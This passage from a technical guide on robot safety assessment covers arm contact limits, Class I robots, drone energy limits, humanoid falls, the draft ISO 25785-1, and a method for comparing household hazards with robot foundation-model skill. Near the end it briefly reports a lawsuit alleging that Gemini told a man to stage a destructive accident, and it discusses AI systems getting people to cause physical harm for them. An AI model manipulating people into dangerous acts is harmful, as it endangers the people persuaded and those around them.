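| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

All four arms exceeded 280 newtons near the centre, the Techman arm by more than half. The same arm at the same speed also pressed much harder in one position than in the other, which a formula with a single fixed mass can't reproduce. A better estimate of the mass did not help. For the Franka arm, Kirschner and colleagues calculated a mass of 2.9 kilograms from its actual pose. This allowed a higher speed, at which they measured 413 newtons. They did not test the speeds for a free hand because they expected more than 500 newtons, the most their device could take.

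They advise against using the formula when a hand is clamped. The errors probably arise because the formula leaves out the motors, which keep pushing until the robot detects the contact and stops. How long this takes depends on the robot's sensors, controller and braking distance.

They also report that the formula greatly overestimates the force on a person's back, which would make it too strict there. This result is less convincing because their table lists the same clamped speeds for the back as for the hand. For the Franka arm, that speed is 0.40 metres per second, whereas the formula allows about 0.95 for the back. A force well below the limit is to be expected at less than half the permitted speed.

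The alternative is to measure the forces, which DGUV requires where there is no experience of what forces to expect. A tester fixes a spring of the right stiffness where the hand or arm would be, lets the robot run into it, and records force and pressure. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find an acceptable speed for one position and one body part. They estimate that three positions and two body parts would take over five hours, and the tester has to repeat the measurements whenever the installation changes. A few measured positions cover much less of what a robot might do if it picks its own movements, because it makes contact in places nobody chose in advance.

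### Class I robots

An assessor could skip much of this work if a robot were too weak to do harm in the first place. ISO 10218-1:2025, the part of the standard that covers the robot without its tool, introduces a class for such machines. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the three conditions for Class I, all of which a robot must meet:

- The moving parts of the arm have a mass of 10 kilograms or less.
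- The tool end can move at no more than 250 millimetres per second.
- The arm can press with no more than 50 newtons.

Every other industrial robot is in Class II, which IBF Solutions expects to include the vast majority. The manufacturer has to judge the arm by the most it could do without safety functions, so a software limit of 250 millimetres per second does not qualify a fast robot for Class I. This makes Class I a threshold on the robot's inherent capability. The Franka arm's moving parts have a mass of about 11 kilograms, which is enough to exclude it from Class I.

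A 10-kilogram mass moving at 0.25 metres per second has 0.31 joules of kinetic energy, about a sixteenth of the 5 joules in a 10-kilogram part moving at 1 metre per second. A 10-kilogram arm has less, because the parts near its base move more slowly than the tool. But the 10 kilograms exclude the gripper and the load, which ISO's *Robotics* defines separately as payload. A 3-kilogram payload raises the upper bound to 0.41 joules.

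ISO has also drafted energy limits for contact with moving parts of machinery in general. The limit for the strictest group in that draft is 0.18 joules per square centimetre, so a 0.31-joule blow would have to spread over at least 1.7 square centimetres to comply.

Because of these limits, the safety functions of a Class I robot need only reach performance level b, whereas those of a Class II robot generally need level d, two grades higher. The reasoning is that a failure matters less in a weak machine. A manufacturer can reach level b with a single unmonitored control channel.

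Ferraro and colleagues, who work at Italy's workplace insurance institute, accept the 50-newton figure. It is below every force limit in DGUV's table, and over the test area of 0.5 square centimetres it produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, just under the lowest pressure limit of 110. But they find that the standard never clearly defines the clamping force testers must measure. The standard also gives the minimum contact area as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another, which changes the resulting pressure by a factor of two.

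Ferraro and colleagues are more concerned about the company that builds the robot into an installation. If a Class I arm is fitted with a welding torch, the complete machine may need safety functions at level c or d. If the arm's stop function meets only level b, the installer has to add monitoring, better components or a separate safety device. The standard does not indicate which Class I arms would make this easy. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that it should instead describe some low-risk uses that are safe by design, probably with conditions beyond mass, speed and force.

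The Class I limits may also allow too much force on the face. In the contact formula, an arm at those limits has an effective mass of 5 kilograms, half its moving mass. If it hit a face at 250 millimetres per second, the predicted force would be about 105 newtons, well above the limit of 65. The 50-newton condition would rule this out only if the test measured the force of an impact as well as steady pressing, and the undefined term leaves that unclear. An assessor should therefore not treat Class I as proof that contact with the head is acceptable.

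Class I is also of little use for assessing robots outside factories. No part of the ISO standard covers consumer products or service robots that the public can reach. If a robot's base moves, the manufacturer has to count the base's mass too, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to be in Class II. The classification also does not account for a walking robot falling on someone with its whole weight.

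### Energy limits for drones over people

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem, because a drone that loses power falls on whoever is below. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted rules for routine flights of small drones over people (14 CFR part 107, subpart D). The rules set up four categories:

| Category | Main condition for the drone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams), including everything attached |
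| 2 | Would injure a person less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) |
| 3 | The same test with 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and no flights over open-air crowds |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate and flies within the limits of its approved manual |

Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The FAA thus regulates sharp parts separately from the force of the blow, much as the robot standards treat pressure separately from force.

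The energy figures describe a reference injury, so a drone that crumples on impact may carry more than 15 joules of kinetic energy if it does no more damage than the rigid object would. This rewards designs that yield and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve that. Padding a robot brings a similar benefit under a test with a measuring spring, but none under the Class I limits, which cover only mass, speed and force.

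The Category 2 reference of 15 joules is the energy of a 1-kilogram rigid object dropped from about 1.5 metres, and is almost 50 times the 0.31 joules of a Class I arm. The contact formula is even stricter for the head, where a force of 130 newtons on a forehead with a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre stores about 0.06 joules, roughly 1/260 of the Category 2 reference.

The two sets of limits have different purposes, which explains much of this gap. A drone should hit someone only if something has gone badly wrong, and the FAA limits how severe the injury may then be. A collaborative robot may touch a worker every day in normal operation, so ISO tries to prevent all but slight pain. For a home robot, an assessor could sensibly use both a pain limit for ordinary contact and an injury limit for rare failures. Setting the injury limit would require data on minor and moderate injuries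 that researchers still largely lack.

### What contact limits leave out

Contact limits assume that the robot is blunt and that the harm comes from its own motion. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked at a US robot safety conference in 2016 whether an inherently weak or force-limited robot is acceptable for work beside people if it handles a knife. An edge that touches the back of the hand over 1 square millimetre reaches the pressure limit at about 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple, which any useful arm can exceed.

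A knife may only cut a hand that is free to move away, but it can stab through a hand that it pins to a table. Kirschner and colleagues note that sharp contact is to be avoided altogether under ISO/TS 15066, so its limits do not provide a safe speed for a robot with a knife. Researchers have begun to collect data for setting such limits for hands, using substitutes for human tissue, as *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) describes. Until there are accepted limits, the practical options are to cover the blade, let the robot use it only behind a guard, or give the job to a person.

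Contact limits don't cover the danger from what a robot carries, such as a pan of hot oil. ISO's robot standard excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. The company that builds the installation has to assess those loads, but in a home there may be no such company.

A robot that holds a person can also do harm by pressing too little. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms needs about 690 newtons of support, several times what the table allows on the chest. If the robot let go to stay within a contact limit, and the person's centre of mass dropped by half a metre, the fall would release about 340 joules. ISO excludes lifting and transporting people from the standard, so designers of care robots can't use the contact limits or Class I to decide how firmly a robot should hold someone.

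Finally, contact limits do not restrict what the robot operates. An arm at the Class I limit can push with more than twice the 22 newtons that an accessible door handle may require. Its classification would not stop it from pressing the start button of a much stronger machine.

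## Walking robots that can fall on people

The contact limits for robot arms rely on the arm staying in place when it stops. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on anyone next to it.

### Why switching off is not a safe state

A machine can stand without power as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A four-wheeled cart always meets this condition in ordinary use, but a walking robot often doesn't, because it tips forward as it steps and catches itself with the other foot.

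*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a humanoid study group at the IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards. The group advises assuming that a walking robot is unstable even when brakes have locked all its joints. If a 66-kilogram robot freezes with both feet flat on the floor and its toes 12 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, a steady push of about 60 newtons at a shoulder height of 1.3 metres would tip it over. A robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall without being pushed.

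An emergency stop is hard to design for a walking robot because cutting the power makes it fall. If the motors stay on to keep it balanced, a robot that may be malfunctioning can still move. It may also need to take another step or swing its arms to come to rest, and could hit someone standing in the way. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, which may be impossible to guarantee for a humanoid in motion.

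### How much energy a fall releases

A falling robot releases energy of *mgh*, where *m* is its mass, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. Prather and Keller collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and give an average mass of 66 kilograms and an average height of 163 centimetres. If the centre of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, a robot of this size releases about 530 joules, over 100 times the energy of a 10-kilogram arm part moving at 1 metre per second. The true figure is a little lower because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still above the floor.

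A single body part usually receives much less energy than this. The robot may hit the person before it has fallen all the way, and a struck head or arm can move aside. The floor and the robot's own joints also absorb some of the energy.

To estimate roughly how large the difference can be, suppose the average robot topples like a stiff, uniform pole and its top hits a seated person's head, 1.2 metres above the floor.

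1. The centre of mass has dropped only 21 centimetres by then, which releases about 139 joules.
2. The top of the pole is moving at about 3.6 metres per second. A pole turning about its foot acts at its top like a third of its mass, or 22 kilograms.
3. If the head weighs 4.4 kilograms and is free to move, the reduced mass of the two bodies is about 3.7 kilograms. About 23 joules then go into compressing the head and whatever hits it.

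That is about 4% of the energy of the full fall, but still nearly 400 times the 0.06 joules that correspond to the contact limit for a forehead. The real energy could be higher, because the robot comes down at an angle and the neck and spine resist a blow from above. If the head could not move at all, it could receive up to the full 139 joules.

A person lying on the floor is in the most danger. The top of the pole reaches the floor at about 6.9 metres per second, faster than an object dropped from the same height, and the person can't move away. The robot may then stay on top of them. It weighs about 650 newtons, so even a quarter of its weight on someone's chest exceeds the 140-newton limit for clamping. Prather and Keller mention toddlers, elderly people and pets among those it could trap.

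### Rodney Brooks's three-metre rule

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. Brooks has built humanoids since the 1990s. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

He is mainly concerned about the motors. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next, whereas current humanoids are stiff and correct their balance with powerful motors that put in large amounts of energy. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and remove the excess energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its legs may swing freely and hit whatever is nearby. The robot that fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang and kept kicking behaved much like this. The energy of such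 a kick comes from the battery, so it adds to the 530 joules.

Brooks also argues that people should not feel reassured by how safe half-size humanoids seem. If all of a robot's lengths grow by a factor *s*, its mass grows by *s*³. He reasons from *F* = *ma* that the motors must then put in *s*³ times as much energy, which is about 3.4 times as much for a robot 50% larger and 8 times as much for one twice the size. He adds that the increase could be greater still, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by *s*². A larger robot may therefore need disproportionately thick and heavy legs.

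But *F* = *ma* gives a force, and energy is force times distance. If the limbs of a robot twice the size have the same acceleration over twice the distance, the motors put in 16 times as much energy. Fall energy also rises sixteenfold, because the mass is eight times as great and the centre of mass drops twice as far. Brooks's figures therefore understate his own argument. The average humanoid and two smaller versions with the same proportions would compare as follows:

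| Height | Mass | Energy of a full fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 m | 8 kg | 33 J |
| 1.22 m | 28 kg | 167 J |
| 1.63 m | 66 kg | 528 J |

The smallest robot releases about as much energy as the 34-joule reference for Category 3 drones, and its head is no higher than an adult's thigh. Real robots don't scale in exact proportion, so an assessor should use the robot's actual mass and height.

Brooks does not derive the distance of 3 metres, but it is plausible. The average robot falling flat reaches 1.63 metres from its feet, or further if its arms stretch out ahead of it. A fall that starts from a lean of 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second without reacting would cover another 1.9 metres in that time, for a total of about 3.5 metres. Someone standing still and paying attention could be safe much closer.

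In the comments on the essay, a reader asked about Digit, a humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics that stores some energy mechanically in each step. Brooks replied that he had been far too close to a Digit when it fell a few years earlier and had not gone near a walking one since. Another commenter, who appears to work for Agility, wrote that newer versions produce the springiness with motors and controls. The commenter said that keeping robots in a separate work cell is accepted practice, and that a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave the cell was conservative. Brooks was sceptical of the timetable. Neither Brooks nor this commenter cited measurements of what a falling robot does to a person.

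### Ways to make a fall less dangerous

The IEEE group gives an example of how to classify robots by their response to a fault, an emergency stop or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to all components at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes to take energy out of the movement |
| 2 | Curls up to cover dangerous surfaces and endanger a smaller area |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
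| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

A Level 2 robot curls up regardless of what is around it, so it could fall on a child next to its feet. Level 3 depends on sensors and software that may have caused the fault. It also needs power, so the group adds a sublevel for robots whose joints keep enough power in reserve to finish the movement after the main supply fails. A Level 4 robot doesn't need any system to work after the failure, because it was already leaning away from people. But it has to detect where people are, and it has no safe direction to fall if they are standing all around it.

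Controlled collapse can reduce the energy and reach of a fall. If the average robot lowers its centre of mass to half its normal height before it loses balance, the remaining fall releases about 260 joules instead of 530.

As with robot arms, making the robot lighter helps mainly when the struck body part can't move. In the seated example, halving the robot's mass halves the energy of the blow if the head is held in place, but reduces it only from 23 joules to about 20 if the head is free. Lighter legs would also kick with less energy.

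Padding helps in either case, but Prather and Keller found only two companies, 1X and Clone, that make humanoids without hard shells. A pad that compresses by 5 centimetres would reduce the average force on the seated person's head to about 460 newtons, still more than three times the contact limit for a forehead. The group also suggests a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas.

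A robot with a wide wheeled base doesn't fall when its power fails, but it can still tip over if it holds a heavy load too far out, and it can't climb stairs. Brooks expects humanoids to get wheels for feet, two at first and perhaps more later. Two wheels may not prevent falls, because a robot that balances on them also falls when it loses power.

The IEEE group gives no test results for any of these remedies. It proposes a test in which testers knock the robot over and measure its impact forces, final pose and recovery time. Until manufacturers publish such data, an assessor has to treat a claim that a robot falls safely as unproven.

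### The lawsuit against Figure

Motors strong enough to keep a stumbling robot from falling can also make it hit someone hard. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the US humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

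Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's allegations. He says that in impact tests in July 2025 a robot moved at superhuman speed and produced 20 times the force at which pain begins, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the steel door. He says he then pressed for an emergency stop button, and that Figure cooperated at first but largely abandoned the work. Figure dismissed him in September.

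Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are falsehoods it will discredit in court. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. The current status of the case is unclear. The press reports date from shortly after the filing, when no court had examined the evidence.

The allegations concern blows, so they are not evidence about falls. The force figures are also hard to interpret without knowing which body part the test represented. Twenty times the contact limit would be 2,600 newtons for a forehead, but 5,600 for a chest that is free to move away.

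### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

ISO is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, regardless of how many legs, wheels or arms they have. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. ISO therefore defined the category by whether a robot can fall when it loses power.

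The project won approval in May 2025 and now involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, after a 36-month schedule that she calls fast for a standard. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, and consultation on it had begun. DIN also lists a European project, started in January 2026, to adopt the standard. ISO's separate draft for other industrial mobile robots will not fill the gap in the meantime, because it excludes those that balance actively.

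Once ISO publishes the standard, it will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover homes or robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control. It will also exclude dangerous loads, as ISO's standard for robot arms does, and hazards from potentially explosive atmospheres, so a walking robot that inspects valves in a chemical plant may need a further assessment. ISO plans a second part on how to integrate these robots into a workplace.

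The experts writing the standard have few established tests to draw on. Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids, and they consider stability the main barrier to using these robots around people. The usual measure of a safety function is its rate of dangerous failures per hour. But a robot can fall even when every part is working, if someone bumps into it too hard or the floor is uneven. The group therefore recommends measuring how often the robot succeeds in particular situations, for example at keeping its balance when pushed or when carrying a load.

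Researchers have ways to calculate how close a robot is to falling. One uses the instantaneous capture point, which is where the robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop. In the simplest model, this point lies *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of the centre of mass, where *v* is the robot's forward speed and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, the distance is about 30 centimetres. If the robot can't get a foot there in time, it needs to take further steps to avoid falling.

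This measure describes only the present moment, and the group wants future standards to require predictions of whether a planned movement will end in a fall. The group also accepts that nobody can test every combination of task, floor and disturbance. Nobody has shown that a robot that does well in a set of tests will stay upright at work.

### What an assessor can use until then

The general procedure of ISO 12100 still applies, with a fall as one of the hazards. Prather and Keller warn against picking convenient requirements out of standards for other robots, but they identify some that can help:

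- ISO 13855 gives methods for calculating how far people must stay from a hazard. For a walking robot, the assessor has to include its reach when it falls, the speeds of the robot and the person, and the time until the robot is at rest. The 3.5 metres calculated above leaves out any delay in detecting the person and any stumbling steps before the fall.
- R15.08-1, a US standard for industrial mobile robots, does not exclude legged machines and requires stable operation during travel. But its stability checks consider only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out.
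- ISO/TS 15066 has contact limits for robots on fixed or stable bases. Nobody knows how to apply them to a humanoid's falling body, so meeting them with its arms does not show that the whole robot is safe.

Keeping people and robots completely apart is the most reliable option in a factory. If people have to come closer, the group suggests that the robot could stop with both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from them. The zone that triggers this response could have a radius equal to the robot's height, with its shape adjusted for the robot's speed and direction. The group offers this zone as an example, not a recommended requirement. By the calculation above, the radius is too short for someone who keeps walking towards the robot.

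Neither approach works for a robot that helps someone out of bed. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, requires designers to minimise the danger of overturning, but it refers to wheelchair tests and does not address robots that balance actively. An assessor can reasonably require such a robot to have a base that stays upright without power, and can check this by switching the robot off in its least stable pose with its heaviest load.

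## Setting limits on skill

A robot arm too weak to bruise anyone can still cause harm by turning on a stove. Limits on force, speed and mass don't prevent this harm, and neither does a stable base, because the energy comes from the stove. An assessor therefore also needs limits on what the robot may operate, and these depend on the robot's skill.

Skill is harder to limit than force, because it takes many trials to measure and can change with a software update. A workable approach is to compare the hazardous acts possible in a place with the acts the robot can complete there. Where the two overlap, a safeguard other than the robot's lack of skill has to prevent the harm.

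### Matching hazardous acts to skill

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the hazardous acts. The assessor goes through every room the robot can reach, including rooms that people will open for it, and notes each store of energy or poison and the triggering act that would release it.
2. Rate the skill each act requires, using the questions about force, precision, steps and time.
3. Measure the robot's skill on a harmless copy of the act, such as a stove with the gas disconnected.
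4. Set a safeguard for every act the robot can do.
5. Repeat the comparison when the software, the tools or the rooms change.

The rating in the second step shows which acts need a trial. One possible scale has five grades:

| Grade | What the act takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bumping into something | Knocking over a candle |
| 1 | One push, pull or turn | Turning a stove knob, opening a lever door |
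| 2 | Gripping an object and putting it somewhere | Laying a cloth on a hot ring |
| 3 | Two movements at once, or a tool | Opening a push-and-turn cap |
| 4 | Steady control of a load that can shift | Carrying a burning pan, lifting a person |

Trials are worth the effort only for acts at grade 2 and above. Pets and toddlers have caused serious accidents with no more skill than grades 0 and 1 require, so an assessor should assume that any robot that can touch the control for such an act can operate it.

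Testing is an expensive way to show that a robot can't do something. A robot that fails all 25 of its trials may still have a true success rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures. Installing a lock often costs less than running 300 trials, so it makes sense to treat the robot as capable unless there is good evidence that it isn't.

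An assessor also cannot infer one robot skill from another, as they could with a person. Someone who can open a drawer can also put a pen in a holder. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of robot foundation models on a Franka arm. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never got a marker into its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of trials.

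### What robot foundation models could do in 2026

RoboColosseum is among the largest tests of such models on real robots. From 17 September to 28 October 2026, paid operators ran four kinds of robot in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories. The robots were the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, the two-armed YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid, all with simple grippers.

In the first part, the operators made up tasks with whatever was at hand. They tested five robot foundation models and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7), none of which had seen examples of those tasks. Across 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, no model completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category, such as opening and closing things or using tools. The success rate fell from 31% on the tasks operators rated easiest to 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

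In the second part, the five robot foundation models learned each task from 100 recorded demonstrations and then had 25 attempts at it. The best of them averaged 82% on the SO-101, 84% on the Franka and 94% on the YAM. On the G1, none completed any of its five tasks even once. These results are for the tasks closest to hazardous acts in a home:

| Task and robot | Best model | Average of five models |
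|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer (Franka) | 100% | 49% |
| Drawer task (YAM) | 100% | 53% |
| Microwave door (YAM) | 100% | 77% |
| Carrying a box (G1) | 0% | 0% |

The two parts used different tasks, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the jump from at most 13% to 82% or more. But a model that did badly without demonstrations could still do well with them. On the Franka, a model called π0.5 came last of the five in the first part and first in the second. An assessor should therefore test a robot again after showing it the task, as testers of child-resistant caps do with children.

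Results from simulations vary at least as much. According to *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 succeeded 97% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks, but only 41% of the time on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Within RoboCasa, it completed 58% of the tasks with doors and drawers and 22% of those that involved picking something up and putting it down. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a 97% success rate for a robot that fails most pick-and-place tasks in simulated kitchens.

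### How to measure skill for a safety decision

For a hazardous act, one success may be enough to start a fire. An assessor therefore needs to know the best performance the robot could plausibly reach and the chance that it succeeds at least once, whereas a buyer needs only the average success rate. A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. The best model in the table opened the drawer every time, although the average success rate was about half.

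Published success rates also leave out some information that matters for safety. RoboColosseum's operators could stop a trial that might damage the robot or the objects, and such trials counted as failures. For safety reasons, they ended one model's drawer test on the YAM after a single trial and another model's microwave test after nine. Both models scored 0%, so a very low score can indicate dangerous behavior rather than an inability to cause harm.

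A robot may also complete the dangerous part of a task and fail the rest. Nguyen and colleagues scored partial progress as well as success. On the Franka, π0.5 got a laptop lid at least nearly shut in all 25 trials but fully closed it in only 17. For each hazardous task, testers should therefore record whether the robot performed the triggering act, such as lighting a burner, whether or not it finished the task.

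#### New settings

Robots usually do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. *X2Real* (2026) reports that its developers' own model had a 54% success rate on simulated tabletop tasks in settings like those it had trained in, but 34% in new ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that such models are usually more sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint or the starting positions of the robot and objects than to changes in lighting or background. Testers with limited time should therefore vary viewpoint and starting positions first.

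For a home robot, though, the result in familiar surroundings may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, and a robot that works in one kitchen for years has a similar advantage. An assessor shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar stove will limit the robot's skill for long.

#### Tools and time

A tool can give a robot more reach or force than its arms have. With π0.5, the YAM used a dustpan and brush to sweep up in all 25 trials, so a broom handle or a spanner lying around may let it operate a control it otherwise couldn't. Assessors should repeat their trials with the tools the robot will find in the house.

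Software tools can make as much difference. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots run by general AI models, collects results for GPT-6 Astra on a simulated set of 42 tasks called RoboDojo. They range from 22% to 85%:

- With direct control of the gripper and a written recipe for each task, Astra succeeded 22% of the time.
- With a small set of general tools, it reached 70%.
- With those tools and about a page of guidance per task, it reached 85%.

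These tests also differed in other ways, so the tools alone can't explain the improvement. With the same direct control, a previous-generation model scored under 1% and Astra scored 22%. Either a new model or new tools can therefore move a robot past a skill threshold without any change to its body.

Time limits can also hide skill. The survey describes a system whose success rate fell from 47% to 1% when testers applied the benchmark's own limit on the number of steps, because 97 of its 99 successes came after that limit. In one test with a real arm, general AI models took about half an hour over tasks that a person does in 20 seconds. Outside a benchmark, where no step limit applies, a robot that slow could still cause harm, for example by lighting a stove burner.

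Many simulations also pause while the model works out its next move. In a simulated city, removing the pause multiplied collisions by about 12 but left the share of completed tasks almost unchanged. An assessor who relies on a paused simulation may therefore judge the robot's skill correctly but badly misjudge its danger to people.

#### Remote operation

If a person can take over the robot remotely, they can apply their own judgement and much of their skill through it. The assessor should have a practised operator try each hazardous act, even if the family never plans to use remote control, because this is the best available test of what the robot's body can do.

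RoboColosseum shows how far a model's skill can fall short of what a robot can physically do. Every model scored zero on five tasks with the G1, but operators had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by controlling the G1 with a virtual-reality headset. If those demonstrations succeeded, as one would expect of training examples, the G1 was physically able to do all five tasks. A better model could close that gap without any change to the robot.

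If a good operator can't make the robot perform an act either, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the robot's body sets the limit. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, points out that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. A model that learns by trial and error instead of from an operator's example might do better.

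### A robot in a home with a stove, medicines and someone who needs lifting

Suppose a family buys a robot with a four-wheeled base, two arms and simple grippers. It runs on a robot foundation model, and the manufacturer's staff can take over remotely. An older woman in the house needs help getting out of bed, and a four-year-old grandchild often visits. The assessor's list might begin like this:

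| Hazardous act | Grade | Can the robot do it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping or turning a stove knob | 0–1 | Assume so | Master switch with a key and a timer |
| Leaving something on a hot ring | 2 | Probably | The same switch |
| Leaving the medicine cupboard open | 1 | Assume so | Self-closing door with a lock |
| Handing over the wrong medicine | 2 | Probably | Dispenser that releases one dose |
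| Opening a child-resistant bottle | 3 | Test it | The lock on the cupboard |
| Pulling someone partly out of bed | 2 | Probably | No lifting, use of a hoist |
| Pressing the button that lowers a hoist | 1 | Assume so | A person holds the control |

#### The stove

Turning a stove knob takes little force and one movement, so the assessor can skip the trial. An instruction to the robot never to touch the stove is worth having, but it depends on the same software that might go wrong. A master switch that cuts off the gas or electricity, and needs a key the robot doesn't have, works even if the robot turns every knob. A timer shuts off the supply if a person unlocks the stove and walks away.

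The drawback is that the robot can't cook alone. If the family wants it to, the key no longer helps, and the assessor has to limit what can happen after the robot lights a burner. Automatic shut-off would still help, and so would restricting the robot to dishes without hot oil. An electric kettle that switches itself off would be a better place to start than a frying pan, although the robot could still spill the hot water.

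#### The medicine cupboard

A robot that can't open a child-resistant bottle could still do harm, so testing for that skill alone isn't enough. It could leave a medicine cupboard open for a grandchild, or bring a grandmother the wrong packet. The robot only has to grip and carry the packet, because she would open it herself.

A lock deals with both acts if neither the robot nor its remote operator can open it. The family can put the day's medicines in a dispenser that releases each dose when it is due, so the robot never has more than one dose. The robot could still give that dose to the wrong person, so a person should hand over any medicine that would be dangerous to the grandchild.

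#### Getting someone out of bed

Harm here comes mostly from an act that the robot starts and can't finish, whereas with the stove it comes from an act that the robot completes. Gripping someone under the arms and pulling takes far less skill than bringing them safely to their feet. A robot that can do the first but not the second is the most dangerous kind, because it has enough skill to get her off the mattress but not enough to avoid dropping her.

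No model in RoboColosseum succeeded in carrying a box with the G1. A person is much heavier than most boxes, moves unpredictably and can be hurt by the grip, so there is no basis for letting a robot like this lift anyone. Even a robot that succeeded 99.9% of the time would drop someone about once every 500 days if it lifted them twice a day. To show a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, the robot would have to lift a dummy about 3,000 times without a failure.

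A hoist is the better choice because it carries the weight while the robot fetches the sling or steadies a chair. But pressing the hoist's button to lower the person is a grade 1 act, so the human helper should hold the control. If there is no helper, the robot can't take their place, and the family needs a human carer or a lifting device built and tested for use without a carer.

### Does clumsiness limit the harm?

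The example treats some acts as dangerous however clumsy the robot is, but not everyone would emphasize those acts. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that to do physical harm, an AI system usually has to persuade a person to act for it. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a destructive accident. The man gave up waiting for a truck that was supposed to arrive and went home. A dexterous robot would remove the need for a willing person. The Institute thinks it is still easier today for AI systems to get people to act than to control a robot, but expects that to change soon.

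Brooks argues that the change will take much longer. Engineers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years, but the standard gripper still has two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, whereas companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on videos of people at work. He calls the idea that humanoids will match human manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He still considers walking humanoids dangerous to stand near, even if they are clumsy.

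RoboColosseum supports Brooks in part, because a success rate of at most 13% on unfamiliar tasks is far below human dexterity. But simple grippers were enough to handle drawers and a microwave door after 100 demonstrations, and few of the hazardous acts in a home require more than that. A robot can burn down a house without being able to do any of the fifteen tasks that Holson listed as possible for an eight-year-old but not for robots, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out.

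The opposing argument is that a robot needs little skill to cause harm if there are already hazards around it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab called Convergent Robotics, share the Institute's concern about dexterous robots, but they also give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot needs only to pick up the knife and hold it out. They say that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. This is true of the contact limits, but ISO 12100's general procedure also requires assessors to consider other hazards.

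Separating short acts from long ones resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose that a robot's chance of completing each step rises from 50% to 90%. Its chance of completing a one-step act then rises 1.8 times. For an act with six steps, all of which have to succeed, the chance rises from 1.6% to 53%, or about 34 times. The Institute is therefore right that clumsiness is a barrier to harm that takes many steps and that dexterity would remove it, but clumsiness offers hardly any protection against harm that takes a single step, such as turning on someone's stove.

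### When more skill means more risk

Skill also has a benefit that this argument leaves out, because a skilled robot drops less and bumps into less. A simple model, which is only an illustration, puts the two effects together:

Risk per act = *a* · *s* · *H* + (1 − *s*) · *h*

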